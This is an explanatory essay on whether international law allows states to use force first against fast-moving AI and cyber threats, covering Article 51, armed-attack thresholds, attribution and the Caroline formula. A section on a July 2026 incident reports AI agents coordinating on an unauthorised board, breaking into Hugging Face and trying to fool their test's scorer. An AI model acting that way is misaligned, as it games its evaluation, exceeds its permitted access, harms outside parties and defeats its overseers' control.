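# Imminence and Anticipatory Self-Defence Against Fast-Moving Digital Threats

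## The ban on force, the right of self-defence and the question of acting first

Anticipatory self-defence is a state's use of force to stop an armed attack that has not yet happened. International law forbids states to use force against one another but makes an exception for self-defence. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether that exception covers a state that strikes first. Among those who think it does, most require the coming attack to be imminent, meaning close enough, in time or in some other respect, to justify force against it.

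The familiar examples of an expected attack are armies gathering at a border and armed groups planning a bombing. Such attacks usually take days or weeks to prepare, and the preparation leaves traces. An AI system in a foreign data centre might do its damage in minutes, with little outward sign beforehand. No treaty directly addresses whether a state may use force against the system's AI infrastructure (the data centres, chips, networks and power supply it runs on) before the system has harmed anyone. The answer therefore has to come from general rules that states wrote in 1945 with bombs and tanks in mind.

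### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans member states from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The article does not specify any weapons. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's highest court, held in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Lawyers now rely on that holding when they apply the rules to computer operations.

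The ban also binds states as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1986 in *Case concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, a dispute over American support for the contra rebels. The court found that laying mines in Nicaragua's ports and attacking its oil installations were uses of force. Arming and training the rebels was also a use of force, on the face of it, but merely sending them money was not.

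The Charter contains two explicit exceptions to its ban on force. The first is force that the Security Council authorises. Authorisation needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The second is self-defence, which a state can invoke without a vote. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means that other states may help the victim if it asks them to.

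Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force. Because "occurs" is in the present tense, a literal reading requires a state to wait for the attack. Many lawyers reject that reading, and the point remains in dispute.

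Article 51 also requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Gill and Ducheine (2013) point out in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* that a state may act without asking permission first and report afterwards, and that a Council resolution ends the right only where the Council intends it to. They contrast Resolution 598 of 1987, which ordered Iran and Iraq to stop fighting, with Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Resolution 1373 imposed a long list of mandatory measures against terrorism and also affirmed the right of self-defence.

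The reporting duty requires states that strike early to put a legal argument in writing. Britain did so after one of its drones killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen, in Syria in August 2015. Its letter to the Council, dated 7 September and quoted in O'Meara's *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks* (2022), described Khan as planning and directing "imminent armed attacks against the United Kingdom". The British government evidently thought that imminence was legally relevant.

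### Necessity and proportionality

Customary law, not Article 51, sets the limits on how much force a defender may use and what it must try beforehand. These limits apply to every act of self-defence, whether the defender acts before or after an attack begins.

Necessity requires that force be the only reasonable means of stopping the attack. (The "plea of necessity" in international law is a separate excuse for breaking a rule and is unrelated to self-defence.) *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) discusses the alternatives a state must find useless or insufficient before it uses force: diplomacy, law enforcement, economic or other non-military pressure, and action by the Security Council. If a firewall or a software patch would reliably and completely block a cyber attack, bombing the attacker is unnecessary and therefore unlawful.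 Going to the Council is perhaps unrealistic when the attack is fast. The Charter requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council could meet within hours, but agreement among its five permanent members in that time is much harder to imagine.

Necessity also restricts the choice of target. O'Meara argues that the defender must, in principle, direct its force only at the source of the armed attack, which rules out a self-replicating computer worm that would spread to bystanders' machines.

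Proportionality requires that defensive force not exceed what is needed to stop the attack. The response need not mirror the attack, so a state may use missiles against a digital armed attack if stopping it requires them. Gill and Ducheine give the example of a warship fired on by a missile battery on shore. The ship may ward off the missile and knock out the battery but may not start a war, though a state that suffers a full invasion may fight one. The International Court of Justice held in its nuclear weapons opinion that states must also weigh harm to the environment when they judge what is necessary and proportionate.

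Gill and Ducheine add another customary condition, immediacy, which is easy to confuse with imminence. Immediacy concerns delay after an attack. A defender may take time to identify its attacker, consult allies and move its forces, but it may not strike back long after the danger has passed. That would be an illegal reprisal, meaning force used as punishment.

The defending state has to make the first judgement on all of this. O'Meara notes that others eventually judge its conduct by an objective standard, sometimes in a court but more often in statements by other governments and international organisations. A sincere belief that force was necessary is therefore not enough to justify it.

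### Three kinds of early self-defence

The vocabulary for acting first is a mess, and a reader who moves between sources without noticing will misread some of them. The clearest scheme is the one that O'Meara adopts in the 2022 article. Anticipatory self-defence is the umbrella term, for any defensive force that a state uses before the armed attack it is meant to stop. Under the umbrella there are two kinds:

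- Pre-emptive self-defence is force against an attack that is imminent. Its legality is disputed.
- Preventive self-defence is force against a possible future attack that is not imminent. Nearly all states and scholars reject it.

Gill and Ducheine make the same distinction but use different terms. They treat "anticipatory" and "preemptive" as synonyms, both meaning a response to a "manifest and unequivocal threat of attack in the proximate future", and use "preventive" for a response to a threat that is still only potential. Their conclusion that anticipatory self-defence is lawful therefore covers only what O'Meara calls pre-emptive self-defence, which is one part of what O'Meara calls anticipatory self-defence.

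Governments have added to the confusion between pre-emptive and preventive force. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration said the United States would "act preemptively" against its enemies even where the time and place of their attack remained uncertain. An attack is hardly imminent if its time and place are unknown, so the doctrine was preventive in O'Meara's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which more than half of the world's states belong, rejected the doctrine in 2014 and also called it "pre-emptive". A reader who took that label literally would conclude that these states had also ruled out force against imminent attacks.

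The rejection of preventive self-defence is among the most settled points in this area of law. Britain, usually a close ally of the United States, has rejected it, and in 2016 the United States itself seemed to return to requiring an imminent attack. O'Meara finds almost no state practice in its favour apart from Israel's. The objection is that a right to attack on conjecture would let powerful states use force nearly anywhere while claiming to obey the law.

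The argument about fast digital attacks must therefore be about the line between the two kinds. Suppose a government fears only that a data centre under construction abroad might one day house a dangerous system. Force against the site would be preventive, and almost no one would defend it as lawful. If the same government has good evidence that a system is about to be turned on its hospitals, it can at least make a respectable legal argument for using force. Most realistic cases will fall between these two, and their outcome depends on what "imminent" means.

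### When a state needs the argument at all

A state needs to claim self-defence only for conduct that Article 2(4) would otherwise forbid. It may harden its own networks without justification under the law on force. It may also act on foreign soil if the host state, where the AI infrastructure is located, consents.

Bombing a data centre without the host state's consent is plainly a use of force, and so is a cyber operation with comparable effects, such as one that wrecks the cooling equipment and sets the building on fire. A cyber operation that only interrupts a service, such as the flood of traffic that disrupted Estonian websites for some hours in 2007, is usually not a use of force, and the state responsible has to justify it under other rules.

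On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) counts all three as struck. A legal analysis on the website Just Security examined the attacks under the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a conflict may fight and what they may target. It set aside the question of whether Iran had any right to use force against the two countries. These issues are normally kept separate, because a state acting in lawful self-defence can still choose an unlawful target, and an aggressor might attack only military targets. Imminence bears only on whether a state may use force at all.

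### The data-centre case

In a hypothetical case, State A learns that an AI system in a data centre in State B may attack A's power grid. The attack would take five minutes, but A needs six hours to prepare a strike on the data centre.

If A begins to prepare when the attack begins, its strike arrives five hours and fifty-five minutes after the attack is over. By then there is nothing left to stop unless further attacks are coming, and a strike that only punishes is a reprisal. To prevent the harm, A would have to decide about six hours ahead, based on what it believes the system will do. The case does not specify who runs the system, whether anyone has told it to attack, whether B's government knows about it, or how good A's information is, since the word "may" covers anything from a rumour to near certainty.

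The nearest guide to what A would have to show is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), which also concerned strikes on infrastructure. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later the United States attacked Iranian offshore oil platforms and claimed self-defence. The Court put the burden on the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, that these were grave enough to be armed attacks, and that its response was necessary and proportionate and hit a legitimate military target. The United States failed on the first point because there was insufficient evidence that Iran had fired the missile.

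State A would carry much the same burden, and because it wants to act first it would have to prove imminence as well. That makes five things:

1. An armed attack. What the system would do to the grid has to be grave enough to count as one.
2. An attacker. A has to identify who is behind the system, whether that is State B or a non-state actor (a group, company or person that is not part of a state and does not act on its behalf).
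3. Imminence. The attack has to be close enough to justify force now.
4. Necessity. Nothing short of force would work. A could perhaps isolate the grid's control systems from the internet for a day, or telephone B's government and ask it to cut the power to the building. If B is willing and able to deal with the problem through its own police, that is normally the course A has to take.
5. Proportionality. A may do no more than stopping the attack requires. If disabling one hall or one power line is enough, A may not level the site. Data centres serve many customers at once, and RUSI reports that the strikes in the Gulf disrupted financial, business and consumer services across the region.

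The condition of imminence assumes that there is a period when an attack is visibly close and the defender can still stop it. If an attack takes five minutes and the response takes six hours, there may be no such period. By the time the attack is close, it is too late to stop it, so the defender would have to strike earlier, when the attack may be only a possibility.

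## Armed attack: what harm counts and who must be behind it

For the purposes of anticipatory self-defence, an attack can be imminent only if it would be an armed attack when it came. State A therefore has to say what it expects the system in State B's data centre to do to the power grid, how grave the harm would be, and whose attack it would be. No treaty defines "armed attack", and O'Meara points out that lawyers have no bright-line test for which cyber operations qualify. Instead, they rely on a phrase from a 1986 judgment about guerrillas.

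### Scale and effects

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands into another state, depending on the "scale and effects" of the operation. The operation counts if it would have been an armed attack, and not just a frontier incident, had regular soldiers carried it out.

A group of international lawyers later applied the phrase "scale and effects" to cyber operations in the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of the law first published in 2013, with a second edition in 2017. Governments have largely followed them. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, surveyed the positions that states had published and found no state that objected to the test. According to the 55 members of the African Union, scale includes how long an attack lasts, what it hits and where, and which weapons the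 attacker uses, while effects means how much damage the attack does.

Most states treat a cyber operation as an armed attack if a bomb that did the same damage would be one. This comparison works well when the operation kills people or breaks things. New Zealand gives the example of an operation that disables the cooling of a nuclear reactor and causes serious damage and loss of life. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) reports a British example, in which an operation disables air traffic control and brings down an airliner. Gill and Ducheine set the threshold for this kind of harm fairly low, at more than nominal casualties or significant physical damage to military or civilian objects.

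For harder cases, the Tallinn Manual lists factors including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the operation intrudes into the victim's systems, and what sort of target it hits. The Manual offers these factors for deciding what counts as a use of force, but Norway, the United States and NATO use similar lists for armed attacks too. Only severity can settle the matter alone. Governments choose different factors and treat their lists as open-ended, so two of them could disagree in good faith about whether the same blackout was an armed attack.

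The United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly taken this view of cyber operations. On the majority view, only graver uses of force qualify, so a state that suffers a lesser one must respond without force. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may use to make the wrongdoer stop.

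### Disruption without physical damage

A cyber operation is more likely to stop a machine from working than to break it, so whether it qualifies as an armed attack may depend on whether loss of function counts as damage. Schmitt and Pakkam list ten states that have said it can, among them Australia, Germany, Iran and Singapore. These states would not count every outage. Singapore refers to a sustained and long-term loss of critical infrastructure, and France doubts that an operation qualifies if its effects are limited or reversible. The Netherlands warns that there is no international consensus on whether attacks that kill no one and destroy nothing can qualify, however serious their other consequences. The first *Tallinn Manual* reports that its experts were divided on the same point.

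Gill and Ducheine accept that disruption alone can be an armed attack if it severely impairs the state's essential functions or stability, lasts a long time, and is beyond the state's ability to repair within a reasonable period. They conceded in 2013 that state practice was too limited to make this certain. The statements governments have published since then tend to support their view, but they concern hypothetical cases.

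It is even more doubtful that purely economic harm counts. Only France has said without qualification that considerable economic damage can make a cyber operation an armed attack, although Schmitt and Pakkam report that officials elsewhere privately share its concern. They also warn that if a cyber operation that wrecks an economy is an armed attack, it is hard to explain why sanctions that do the same amount of damage are not. The states that adopted the Charter understood that economic pressure was not force, and nearly all states still hold that sanctions are not force.

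The flood of traffic that hit Estonian websites in 2007 was not an armed attack on any of these views. An attack of this kind leaves the machines intact, and they recover once the traffic stops. Gill and Ducheine consider it neither a use of force nor an armed attack.

Stuxnet is much harder to classify. This malicious software, reportedly American and Israeli, came to light in 2010 after it had infected computers at Iran's Natanz plant. It altered the speed setting of the plant's uranium centrifuges while the operators saw nothing wrong. Haataja puts the damage at about 1,000 centrifuges and reports that lawyers generally regard the operation as a use of force. Gill and Ducheine admit that one could argue it was an armed attack, but they prefer to call it sabotage. It hurt nobody, it seems to have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only some months, and Iran did not depend on nuclear power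 for its electricity.

For Gill and Ducheine, physical destruction is therefore not quite enough by itself, and its effect on the country also matters. On the American view, Stuxnet, which the United States reportedly helped to write, would have given Iran a right to respond with force, subject to necessity and proportionality, simply because it was an unlawful use of force.

In the data-centre case, the attack on A's grid would last five minutes, but its duration matters less than how severe and lasting its effects are. If the system only opens circuit breakers and engineers close them the same evening, the attack resembles the one on Estonia more than a bombing, unless the blackout kills people. If the system burns out large transformers and leaves cities dark for weeks in winter, nearly every state would call it an armed attack. The contested case is one in which the system wipes the grid's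 control software and the power stays off for two weeks, but no equipment is physically damaged. Singapore and Italy have described armed attacks in terms that could cover this, while the Netherlands would point to the lack of consensus.

Because A wants to act before any of this happens, it has to rely on a forecast of the effects. Australia's position on uses of force is to consider the direct and indirect consequences that the attacker intends or that could reasonably be expected. Deaths in hospitals without power would count under that approach. But A would need some evidence of which kind of blackout it faced. If A knows only that a system "may attack the grid", it cannot tell whether the result would amount to an armed attack.

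### Adding up small attacks

Few cyber operations are grave enough on their own to count as armed attacks, but hostile states and groups often run campaigns of many small ones. Under an older argument called the accumulation of events, which lawyers developed for border raids and terrorism, a victim may treat a series of minor attacks as one armed attack.

The Tallinn experts accepted that the argument applies to cyber operations if the same attacker, or attackers acting in concert, carried out the incidents, the incidents are related, and together they reach the necessary scale and effects. France and Singapore have said much the same, and Schmitt and Pakkam note that NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a cumulative set of malicious cyber activities could amount to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice has not endorsed the theory or ruled it out. In the Oil Platforms case,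 it found that the incidents the United States complained of did not amount to an armed attack, whether taken singly or together.

The argument for counting small attacks together is that an attacker could otherwise do unlimited damage through a series of attacks, each slightly too small to justify self-defence. The danger is that almost any state can compile a long list of a rival's intrusions and use it to justify force. The conditions limit this only if states apply them literally. Ten one-hour outages amount to ten hours without power, which is still not weeks, and a hundred thefts of data are still espionage.

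Accumulation could also let State A argue that it is responding to an attack already under way, which would make it depend much less on the disputed right to act first. Suppose the system in B has knocked out several of A's substations over the past month, and A expects it to attack the rest. Gill and Ducheine treat a connected series of this kind as a single phased attack. A could use this argument if the earlier strikes were grave enough in total, but not if the system had never harmed anyone.

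### A state runs the system

An armed attack requires someone behind it as well as grave harm. In the simplest version of the data-centre case, B's own armed forces or intelligence service operates the AI system. Under the attribution rules of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, a state is responsible for what its organs do, and for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

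Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that the rules of attribution do not change when software chooses the steps of an operation, although autonomy can make it harder to find out who was responsible. If a military unit uses an autonomous capability, the operation is attributable to the unit's state, whether or not the unit foresaw the consequences. Haataja reaches the same result by treating such software as a tool that humans control in advance, when they set the goal and switch the system on.

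A state can use force against another state without intending to harm it, because intention is not generally regarded as part of the ban on force. Haataja illustrates this with a hypothetical "AI Stuxnet", which receives only the goal of disrupting the Natanz centrifuges and works out its own methods. If it also wrecked machinery in a third country, the state that designed and activated it would have used force against that country. Haataja adds that systems which learn their own methods are more likely to cause such unintended harm than the original Stuxnet, whose programmers had tailored it to known equipment.

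That settles whether the state broke the ban, but an armed attack may also require intent. In the Oil Platforms case, which concerned in part a mine that struck the tanker *Bridgeton*, the International Court of Justice remarked that nobody had shown that Iran laid the mine with the specific intention of harming that ship or other American vessels. The remark suggests that purpose matters. The United States likewise includes the actor's intent among the factors for recognising an actual or imminent armed attack. Most of the Tallinn experts disagreed and held that only scale and effects count, though they expected that any state answering an accident with force would find it hard to meet the condition of necessity.

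Self-defence is harder to justify when the harm is accidental. For example, an AI system that B's spies are using to map A's grid might trip the grid by mistake. If B telephones at once, explains and shuts the system down, A has nothing left to stop, so force is unnecessary however the incident is classified in law. If B denies everything and the outages continue, A's case for using force is much stronger. Accidents are also a poor basis for striking early, since some accounts of imminence require an attacker to be "clearly committed" to the attack, and a state that causes harm by accident has made no such commitment.

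### A company or group runs it

If a company or an armed group operates the system, A can still try to attribute the attack to B. The Nicaragua judgment allows this when a state sends the group, when the group acts on the state's behalf, or when the state is substantially involved in the operation. Sympathy is not enough, and ordinary material support generally is not either, although Gill and Ducheine think very substantial support might be. A government meets this standard if it tells the company what to attack, but comes nowhere near it by giving the company tax breaks and cheap electricity for its data centre.

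Governments disagree about whether an attack with no state behind it can count as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam list the United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and Britain among those that say it can. Brazil and the African Union disagree, and France mostly sides with them. However, France invoked self-defence against the Islamic State group in Syria, arguing that the group resembled a state, and it accepts that the law may change.

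Article 51 mentions an armed attack against a state but does not say that a state must commit it, so some argue that it covers attacks by non-state actors. They also point to the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the Security Council referred to the right of self-defence and NATO invoked its collective defence clause, although the attacker was al-Qaeda. Gill and Ducheine add that the right exists so that states can ward off armed attacks, and that some armed groups can do as much harm as an army.

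Opponents of the wider reading can cite the International Court of Justice, which cast doubt on it in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory and its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo, though several of its judges disagreed. Brazil's objection bears more directly on AI. Brazil argues that because cyber operations are so hard to attribute, other states may be unable to check whether a claim of self-defence against a private hacker is honest, and powerful states could use such claims as cover for repeated small military actions.

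Neither side's case is strong enough for A to treat the matter as settled. The African Union alone accounts for more than a quarter of the UN's members, and even the states on the permissive side have based their case on organised groups that set out to kill people. An AI company is a different kind of actor, so claiming self-defence against one would stretch the precedents. The stretch would be modest if the company deliberately used its system to attack A's hospitals. If the company had been careless with a product, A would be asking other states to accept both a non-state attacker and an unintended attack.

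The attack must also come from outside A's territory; otherwise it is a matter for A's police. An armed attack by a company does not make B, its host state, an attacker. B has a duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states, and breaches it by knowingly doing nothing. Whether A may then use force on B's soil is a separate dispute, which the Bethlehem principles address.

### Nobody controls it

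In the strangest version of the case, no one is directing the system. Its developer may have lost control of it, or it may have copied itself onto rented servers in B and be pursuing some goal in a way that nobody chose. The existing literature is of limited help because scholars tend to write about operations that someone directs. Haataja and Schmitt both expressly assume that a state is responsible for the operations they discuss.

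One can argue that such a system cannot commit an armed attack, because no one is attacking. Gill and Ducheine describe self-defence as a right to repel an unlawful use of force, and software cannot act unlawfully, since international law places no duties on it. Haataja says that autonomous cyber capabilities are not separate entities under the law. On this view, a runaway system resembles a wildfire that crosses a border, which is not an armed attack even if it does terrible damage and the neighbour failed in its duty to contain it.

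The reply is that the right of self-defence depends on effects. States have repeatedly said that the legal character of a cyber operation depends on its consequences. A's homes lose heating and its hospitals lose power whether a general, a criminal or nobody gave the order. If many states could extend the right to attacks by al-Qaeda because they were as destructive as a state's, the same reasoning might extend to attacks by software. A rule that left A defenceless against the least controllable attacker would also be perverse.

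The reply has moral force, but it applies the scale-and-effects test too broadly. The court used the test to classify the acts of armed bands sent by a state, and governments use it to classify cyber operations that somebody has carried out. It measures how grave an attack is, on the assumption that there is an attacker. The extension to al-Qaeda does not solve this problem either, because it replaced a state with a group of people who had planned mass murder, so the attack still had an author. As the law stands, the argument that no one attacks seems stronger for a system that truly has no operator.

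Such systems may be rarer than the phrase "nobody controls it" implies, since people trained the system, started it, and own the machines it runs on. If B's army launched it and lost control, B is still responsible for the force under Haataja's reasoning. If a company launched it, the question is whether a non-state actor can commit an armed attack by accident. B's later conduct may also change its position. If A asks B to cut the power to the data centre, and B refuses because it approves of what the system is doing to A, B comes close to adopting the system's conduct as its own, which would give A a state to hold responsible.

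Where none of this applies, A can ask B for consent to intervene. A could also invoke the plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril but not an attacker. But many lawyers doubt that the plea can ever excuse force, so it is more useful for justifying an intrusion that quietly disables the system than an air strike.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 partly matched this last version of the case. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a colleague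 from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of them had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in earnest on 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

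The harm was limited. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), Hugging Face identified unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Cameron's *The five-day gap* describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines and changed its credentials. Nobody died, nothing was physically destroyed, and no essential service failed. The break-in therefore falls well short of an armed attack on any of the tests above, and it also falls short of a use of force. It belongs with the theft of data and other intrusions that Gill and Ducheine place outside the law of self-defence.

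The intrusion would also have failed the authorship requirement, because no state ordered it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes it as an American model hacking into an American company, so there was no foreign attacker either. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and lawyers have discussed it as a computer crime problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that a 1990 computer misuse statute may not cover a company that releases a harmful system through negligence or recklessness. International law on the use of force has a similar difficulty with harm that a company causes unintentionally.

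Suppose the same agents had been running in State B and had shut down State A's grid for three weeks to cheat on their test. The effects would probably be grave enough to count as an armed attack. State A could add up what each agent did, since they all came from one company's test and acted in concert. But the only possible attacker would be the company, which had set the agents a task and had not wanted this result. Brazil and the African Union would say that no armed attack had taken place. The United States could say that one had, though no one would have made that argument about a failed product test before.

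The incident also weakens an assumption the older literature relied on. In 2013 Gill and Ducheine thought a non-state group was unlikely to carry out a devastating cyber attack, partly because it would need considerable time, skilled people and probably the help of a capable state. The OpenAI agents did not cause devastation, but they organised a large intrusion within days, with no state behind them and no human directing the attack.

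OpenAI gave METR's investigators access after the attack, so they could read much of the agents' reasoning and had evidence of motive that a victim of human hackers almost never gets. Hugging Face had no such access during the attack. When it first disclosed the break-in, it could not say who was responsible, and it learned only five days later, when OpenAI came forward. A government in that position, with its grid down, would not have known which company to contact or which data centre to strike.

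## The Caroline formula and whether it survived the UN Charter

The best-known test of how close an attack must be to justify force in self-defence comes from an April 1841 letter by the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, about the burning of the steamboat Caroline. Lawyers call his wording the Caroline formula. Many treat it as the legal standard for using force against an imminent attack, but others doubt that it was ever law, or that it remained law under the UN Charter.

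### The raid on the Niagara River

In December 1837 Britain was putting down a rebellion in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario. Some of the defeated rebels fled to New York State, gathered American supporters, and on 16 December occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. According to the later British account, by 29 December they had several hundred men and twelve cannon on the island and were firing at the Canadian shore. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer of 45 tons, carried men and weapons to them.

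That night a British-Canadian force set out to capture the boat. The raiders expected to find it at Navy Island, in British territory, but it was moored at Schlosser, on the American side. They attacked it anyway, set it on fire and towed it into the current above Niagara Falls. An American, Amos Durfee, was killed.

The lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada at once defended the raid as a necessary measure of self-defence, according to *The case of Alexander McLeod*. The United States demanded redress, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer the American minister in London. The dispute had cooled by 1839 but flared up again in November 1840, when New York arrested a British Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for his alleged part in the raid. In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, a review of the Canadian law professor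 Craig Forcese's history of the affair, Waxman (2018) reports that one American general put the risk of war with Britain at 50 per cent in the autumn of 1841. A jury acquitted McLeod, but the two governments still had to settle whether the raid had been lawful.

### Webster's demand and Ashburton's answer

Webster set out the American position in a letter to the British minister in Washington on 24 April 1841, reprinted in *Diplomatic and Official Papers*. He accepted that nations have a right of self-defence. But Britain had used force inside a country with which it was at peace, so it had to show that its need to defend itself was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces "did nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster then listed what this meant for the *Caroline*. Britain had to prove that:

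- warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless;
- the raiders could not have waited for daylight;
- they could not have tried to separate the innocent from the guilty;
- seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough.

Webster did not believe that Britain could prove any such necessity.

Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to settle its quarrels with the United States, replied on 28 July 1842. He accepted Webster's statement of the law but disputed the facts. If a man standing on ground you have no right to enter strikes at you with a weapon long enough to reach you, he asked, how long must you wait for the authorities there to stop him? By his account, the British had complained to no effect, and an American militia regiment on a nearby island had looked on while the rebels fired. He said the raiders attacked at night because they thought it would cost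 fewer lives, and towed the burning boat into the river to protect the people of Schlosser.

His answer on "no moment for deliberation" was weaker. He argued that the expedition had planned to capture the boat in British territory and only found out on the spot that it was on the other shore. That may explain why the raiders crossed the border without asking anyone, but it does not show that they attacked the boat without deliberation, since capturing it was the purpose of the expedition.

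Ashburton admitted that the raid had violated American territory and regretted that Britain had not explained and apologised at the time. On 6 August Webster repeated the formula, welcomed Ashburton's acceptance of it, and dropped the complaint. The two governments never agreed on whether the raid satisfied the formula.

### The formula phrase by phrase

The Caroline formula requires the necessity of self-defence, meaning the need to act, to be "instant". It does not contain the word "imminent", but modern lawyers usually ask whether the attack is imminent. The two tests produce the same result when a defender can react quickly, because the need to act then arises only when the attack is close. They differ when the defence is slow, because the last chance to stop an attack may then come a day before it happens.

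"Overwhelming" suggests that the state's survival must be at stake. In *Docking the Caroline*, Green compares the formula with what states have done since 1945 and finds that they do not require such a grave threat. Most governments accepted that Britain could use force to retake the Falkland Islands in 1982, although Argentina's occupation posed no threat to Britain's existence. An attack on State A's power grid would likewise not have to endanger A's existence to justify self-defence.

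"No choice of means" can be read strictly, so that a state must have tried every peaceful remedy and failed, or more loosely, so that it need only show it had no reasonable alternative to force. Green prefers the looser reading. Webster's letter supports it, since he would have excused Britain from warning the people on the boat if a warning was impracticable or pointless. This part of the formula survives almost unchanged as the modern condition of necessity.

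"No moment for deliberation" is the hardest phrase to take literally, because governments nearly always deliberate before they use force. Britain responded in the Falklands twenty-three days after the invasion, and the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait waited about five months. Both responded to attacks that had already happened, so they concern immediacy, not imminence. But if states do not insist on the phrase even in such cases, they probably do not treat Webster's words as a fixed code. Green finds that they do insist on some closeness in time. When Britain sent troops to Jordan in 1958 to protect it from an attack that had not yet happened, Jordan was careful to describe the threat as imminent.

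The Caroline formula also requires that the defender do nothing "unreasonable or excessive", an early form of proportionality. Green points out that this requirement gives no method for measuring excess.

### Was the raid an act of anticipation?

By the time of the *Caroline* raid, the rebels had occupied Canadian soil and shelled the mainland and the shipping on the river. Ashburton wrote that they had attacked British territory before the raid, and although he was not a neutral witness, Forcese's archival research supports his account. Lawyers still usually cite the *Caroline* as a case about striking first, as does Green, on the basis that the rebels had not yet attacked British territory. Forcese sees the raid as an attempt to weaken an attack that was already weeks old, and finds its later use in debates about anticipation "astonishing". Waxman agrees and admits to having made the same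 mistake.

The formula is still relevant to anticipation, because Webster worded it generally and later tribunals applied it to states that had struck first. But the raid itself is a poor precedent for a first strike, since the rebels had already opened fire and the United States never accepted that the British response was lawful.

### Was the formula ever law?

Critics of the formula argue that it dates from a period when states could lawfully go to war, so it cannot define an exception to a ban that did not yet exist. Gill and Ducheine reply that the raid was not a war, and that even in 1837 a state that used force across a border in peacetime, for instance to chase armed bands, had to justify it legally, as Britain did. They list Brownlie, Dinstein and Gray among the scholars who give little or no weight to pre-1945 practice, and Bowett, Franck and Waldock among those who think it still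 matters.

Their reply shows that force short of war needed a justification, but not that the justification had to be as strict as Webster's. In 1807 Britain attacked the Danish fleet and bombarded Copenhagen because it feared that Napoleon would launch an attack from Denmark, and it called the operation necessary for the nation's preservation. The United States itself sent forces into Spanish Florida in 1817 and claimed self-defence. Green doubts that any of these actions would have met Webster's test. Two governments also could not create a rule for all states by exchanging letters.

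Critics also point out that the people on Navy Island were private persons whom no state had sent. In 2001 the International Law Commission wrote that the incident "really involved the plea of necessity", which is a separate excuse for breaking a rule. If that is right, the formula may have nothing to do with self-defence. But Webster and Ashburton both wrote of self-defence, and Green finds that the term appears in the correspondence far more often than its rivals, although Palmerston seems to have thought in terms of necessity. People at the time also used the two terms, along with "self-preservation", more or less interchangeably, so a sharp modern distinction may not fit the case.

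If the *Caroline* was a case of self-defence, it is an old example of a state claiming that right against private persons on a neighbour's territory. This is close to A's position in the data-centre case if a company runs the system. But if the *Caroline* was a case of necessity, A cannot use it as an example of self-defence.

Green thinks most of this history is irrelevant. A rule can begin as one diplomat's phrase and become binding later if enough states adopt it, so their conduct since 1945 matters more. Green finds that states have rarely cited the *Caroline* in that period. Israel did so after its 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, Iraq did so in its war with Iran in 1980, and Ghana quoted the formula during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The International Court of Justice has never mentioned the incident in a judgment on self-defence. By contrast, states refer to necessity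 and proportionality almost every time they argue about self-defence, and the court has repeatedly called both conditions customary law. Green concludes that the formula remains a useful guide to customary rules but is not itself one of them.

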